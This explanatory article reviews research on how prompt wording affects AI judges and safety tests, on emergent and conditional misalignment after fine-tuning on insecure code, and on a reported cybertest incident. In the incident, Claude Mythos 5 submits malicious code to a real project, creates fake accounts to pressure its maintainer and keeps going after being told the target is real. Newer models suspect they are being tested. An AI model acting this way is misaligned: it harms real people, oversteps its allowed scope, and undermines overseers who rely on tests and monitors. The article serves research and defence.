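Llama 3 8B, for example, always gave a summary the same coherence rating when the instruction stayed the same. When the instruction's wording changed, it gave the same rating only 66.8 percent of the time, a loss of 33.2 points. The table shows the average loss for each task.

| Task | Judge's decision | Average loss (points) | Clearly more than 2 points? |
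|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rate a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | Yes |
| Factuality | Is the statement correct? | 5.7 | Yes |
| Preference | Which of two replies is better? | 4.5 | Not established |
| Relevance | Which of two passages fits the query? | 3.4 | Not established |

In the last column, models from the same company count as related evidence because they may share weaknesses. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, but only after seeing the first judge's results.

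Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent ratings. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Larger judges were not consistently more stable. For Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the losses were 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on factuality and 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance.

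A small loss can also result from an unreliable judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through agent software instead of a direct connection, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8 to 68.4 percent. Its agreement between wordings fell less, from 79.2 to 56.0 percent, so the loss, which is the difference between these two rates, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The averages in the table therefore leave out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time.

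The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which the better answer always came first and one instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no. The new version corrects both errors, but it includes no OpenAI models, and nobody has independently checked that the paired instructions require the same judgement.

None of the four tasks concerns harmful content, but *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gives the same judge several equivalent instructions for a safety test. The judge consistently classified more replies as harmful when the instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they used similar descriptions. Without human labels, the study can't show which version is more accurate, but it shows that a published harm rate depends partly on the judge's prompt.

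### Formats that resemble harmful training data

A change of format can also affect what a model recommends and the values it expresses. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment and found that it was stronger when a question looked like a coding task.

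Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) investigated this link with format in *Conditional misalignment*. In one of the original training examples, reproduced in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a user supplies an unfinished program with a comment marking the gap, and the model has to complete it. In the follow-up experiments, Dubiński and colleagues asked fine-tuned models eight ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question plainly, then again with an instruction to answer as a Python string in a template containing a similar comment.

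After fine-tuning on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the plain questions, but the rate was 22.3 percent with the Python format. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 31.2 percent with the Python format and below 2.1 percent without it. Some misalignment remained in the Python format even when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code.

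Bad behaviour increased here when the prompt more closely resembled a harmful part of the training data, whereas accuracy usually falls when a prompt resembles the training data less. The plain questions didn't resemble the insecure code, so a standard test could miss the problem.

A related experiment suggests that the unusual format alone doesn't cause misaligned answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. The model later gave misaligned answers to 7.1 percent of questions presented as class material and to almost no plain questions. A version fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of question. But the effect varied between models and was only 0.3 percent for GPT-4o.

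The cue can also be a topic. After fine-tuning on recipes, 20 percent of which were poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but none to a user who was bored on a road trip.

Further training removed most of the misalignment. GPT-4o models fine-tuned first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time in the Python format, still about ten times the rate for plain questions. The researchers deliberately used harmful data and measured what the models wrote, not what they did as agents. The results show that a format can bring out bad behaviour a model has learned, but they give little indication of how often ordinary training links a format to bad behaviour.

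### What can a safety test with one wording show?

Many safety tests give a model requests it should refuse, each in a single standard wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 370 such requests, each in the standard wording and in four other wordings with the same intent.

The average rate of unsafe answers changed little, and most of the significant changes were improvements. But depending on the model, between 5 and 13 percent of requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe answer in at least one other wording.

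More attempts give a model more chances to fail, so the researchers also gave two of the models the standard wording five times, with random variation kept to a minimum. None of the 370 requests changed from a safe answer to an unsafe one, so the wording, rather than repetition, caused most of the difference. New wording also made models too cautious, and they refused 6 to 18 percent of harmless requests in at least one new wording after answering them in the original. Changes in both directions look more like general instability than a weakening of safeguards.

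Testing a few more wordings reveals considerably more unsafe answers. On average, one wording revealed about 53 percent of the unsafe answers that all five revealed together, and three revealed about 85 percent. These figures don't show how many more unsafe answers might be found with more than five wordings.

An invented example shows why variety can matter more than repetition. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs with one wording in ten, and never with the others. A tester who picks one wording at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. Testing 100 wordings once each, ten of them the bad kind, would reveal at least one failure with probability

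1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A thousand runs of one prompt without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate with that wording is below about 0.3 percent. They provide little evidence about other wordings, so they can't establish how a model behaves across all the ways people might make the same request. A test with one wording can still reveal common failures and, if the ranking of models is stable across wordings, help compare them.

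### An attack that continued despite new facts

Sometimes a change to the prompt affects a model's behaviour too little. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test allowed internet access and turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

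Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its earlier steps, and the researchers edited that summary when the model was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. These edits gave the model reasons to stop, so they changed more than the wording.

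Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 edits, a result that would occur less than about 5 percent of the time if its true rate were below 89 percent. Yet with only about four edits, it usually said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. An explicit section telling it not to attack had much more effect, but the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

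In the replays without that section, behaviour stayed the same even though the prompt's meaning had changed, which is the reverse of prompt sensitivity. Mythos 5 would have scored perfectly on the 16-edit version if only consistency were measured, so stable behaviour is not necessarily safe.

The measured gap between what models said and what they did also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes in situations where they would continue. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. Asking a model about a situation is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it does.

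Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. GPT-5.5 never did, although it had often continued the attack in the replays. One reason may be that the replays began with an attack already under way. In the replays, preparation also counted as continuing the attack, while the percentages here include only attempts to deliver the code.

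Newer Anthropic models did much better, at 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But they also raised the possibility that researchers were testing their alignment (whether they act as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, there is a distribution shift between the test and real use, and rewording the same scenario may not remove it. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because it said in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning made-up output.

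### Ordinary faults or a safety problem?

Much of this evidence supports the view that these are ordinary reliability faults, and none of them resembles a market crash or a pandemic. Zhou and colleagues treat the effect of wording as a measurement problem that testers can reduce by using several wordings and reporting the uncertainty. A conference can have a person check every flagged citation. Researchers can compare a judge model's verdicts with human ones and ask it the same question in different ways.

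Repeated sampling works best when errors are infrequent and independent. If a judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, and its errors under three wordings are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

But GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76 percent of genuine newer papers. By the same calculation, taking the majority of three verdicts would raise that to 85 percent, because majority voting makes the more common answer even more frequent, whether or not it is right. For these papers, the model needs better information or a person to check its verdicts.

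A vote across several attempts also can't undo harm from one of them, such as malicious code that an agent has already submitted. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend secure test environments and monitoring, so that a model can't cause harm even if it tries. These are ordinary engineering measures, but a monitor may miss an attack if it accepts the model's explanation. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad reasoning. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, even though many human programmers keep such a file.

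The incident is closer to the harm that Hendrycks and colleagues feared than a wrong exam answer is, but it wasn't a Black Swan, because the attack recurred so reliably in the replays that more testing in a secure environment could have revealed it. It also isn't clear that distribution shift caused the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training for good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would be a distribution shift. They also suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, which would be a fault in the training itself. They didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to decide between these explanations.
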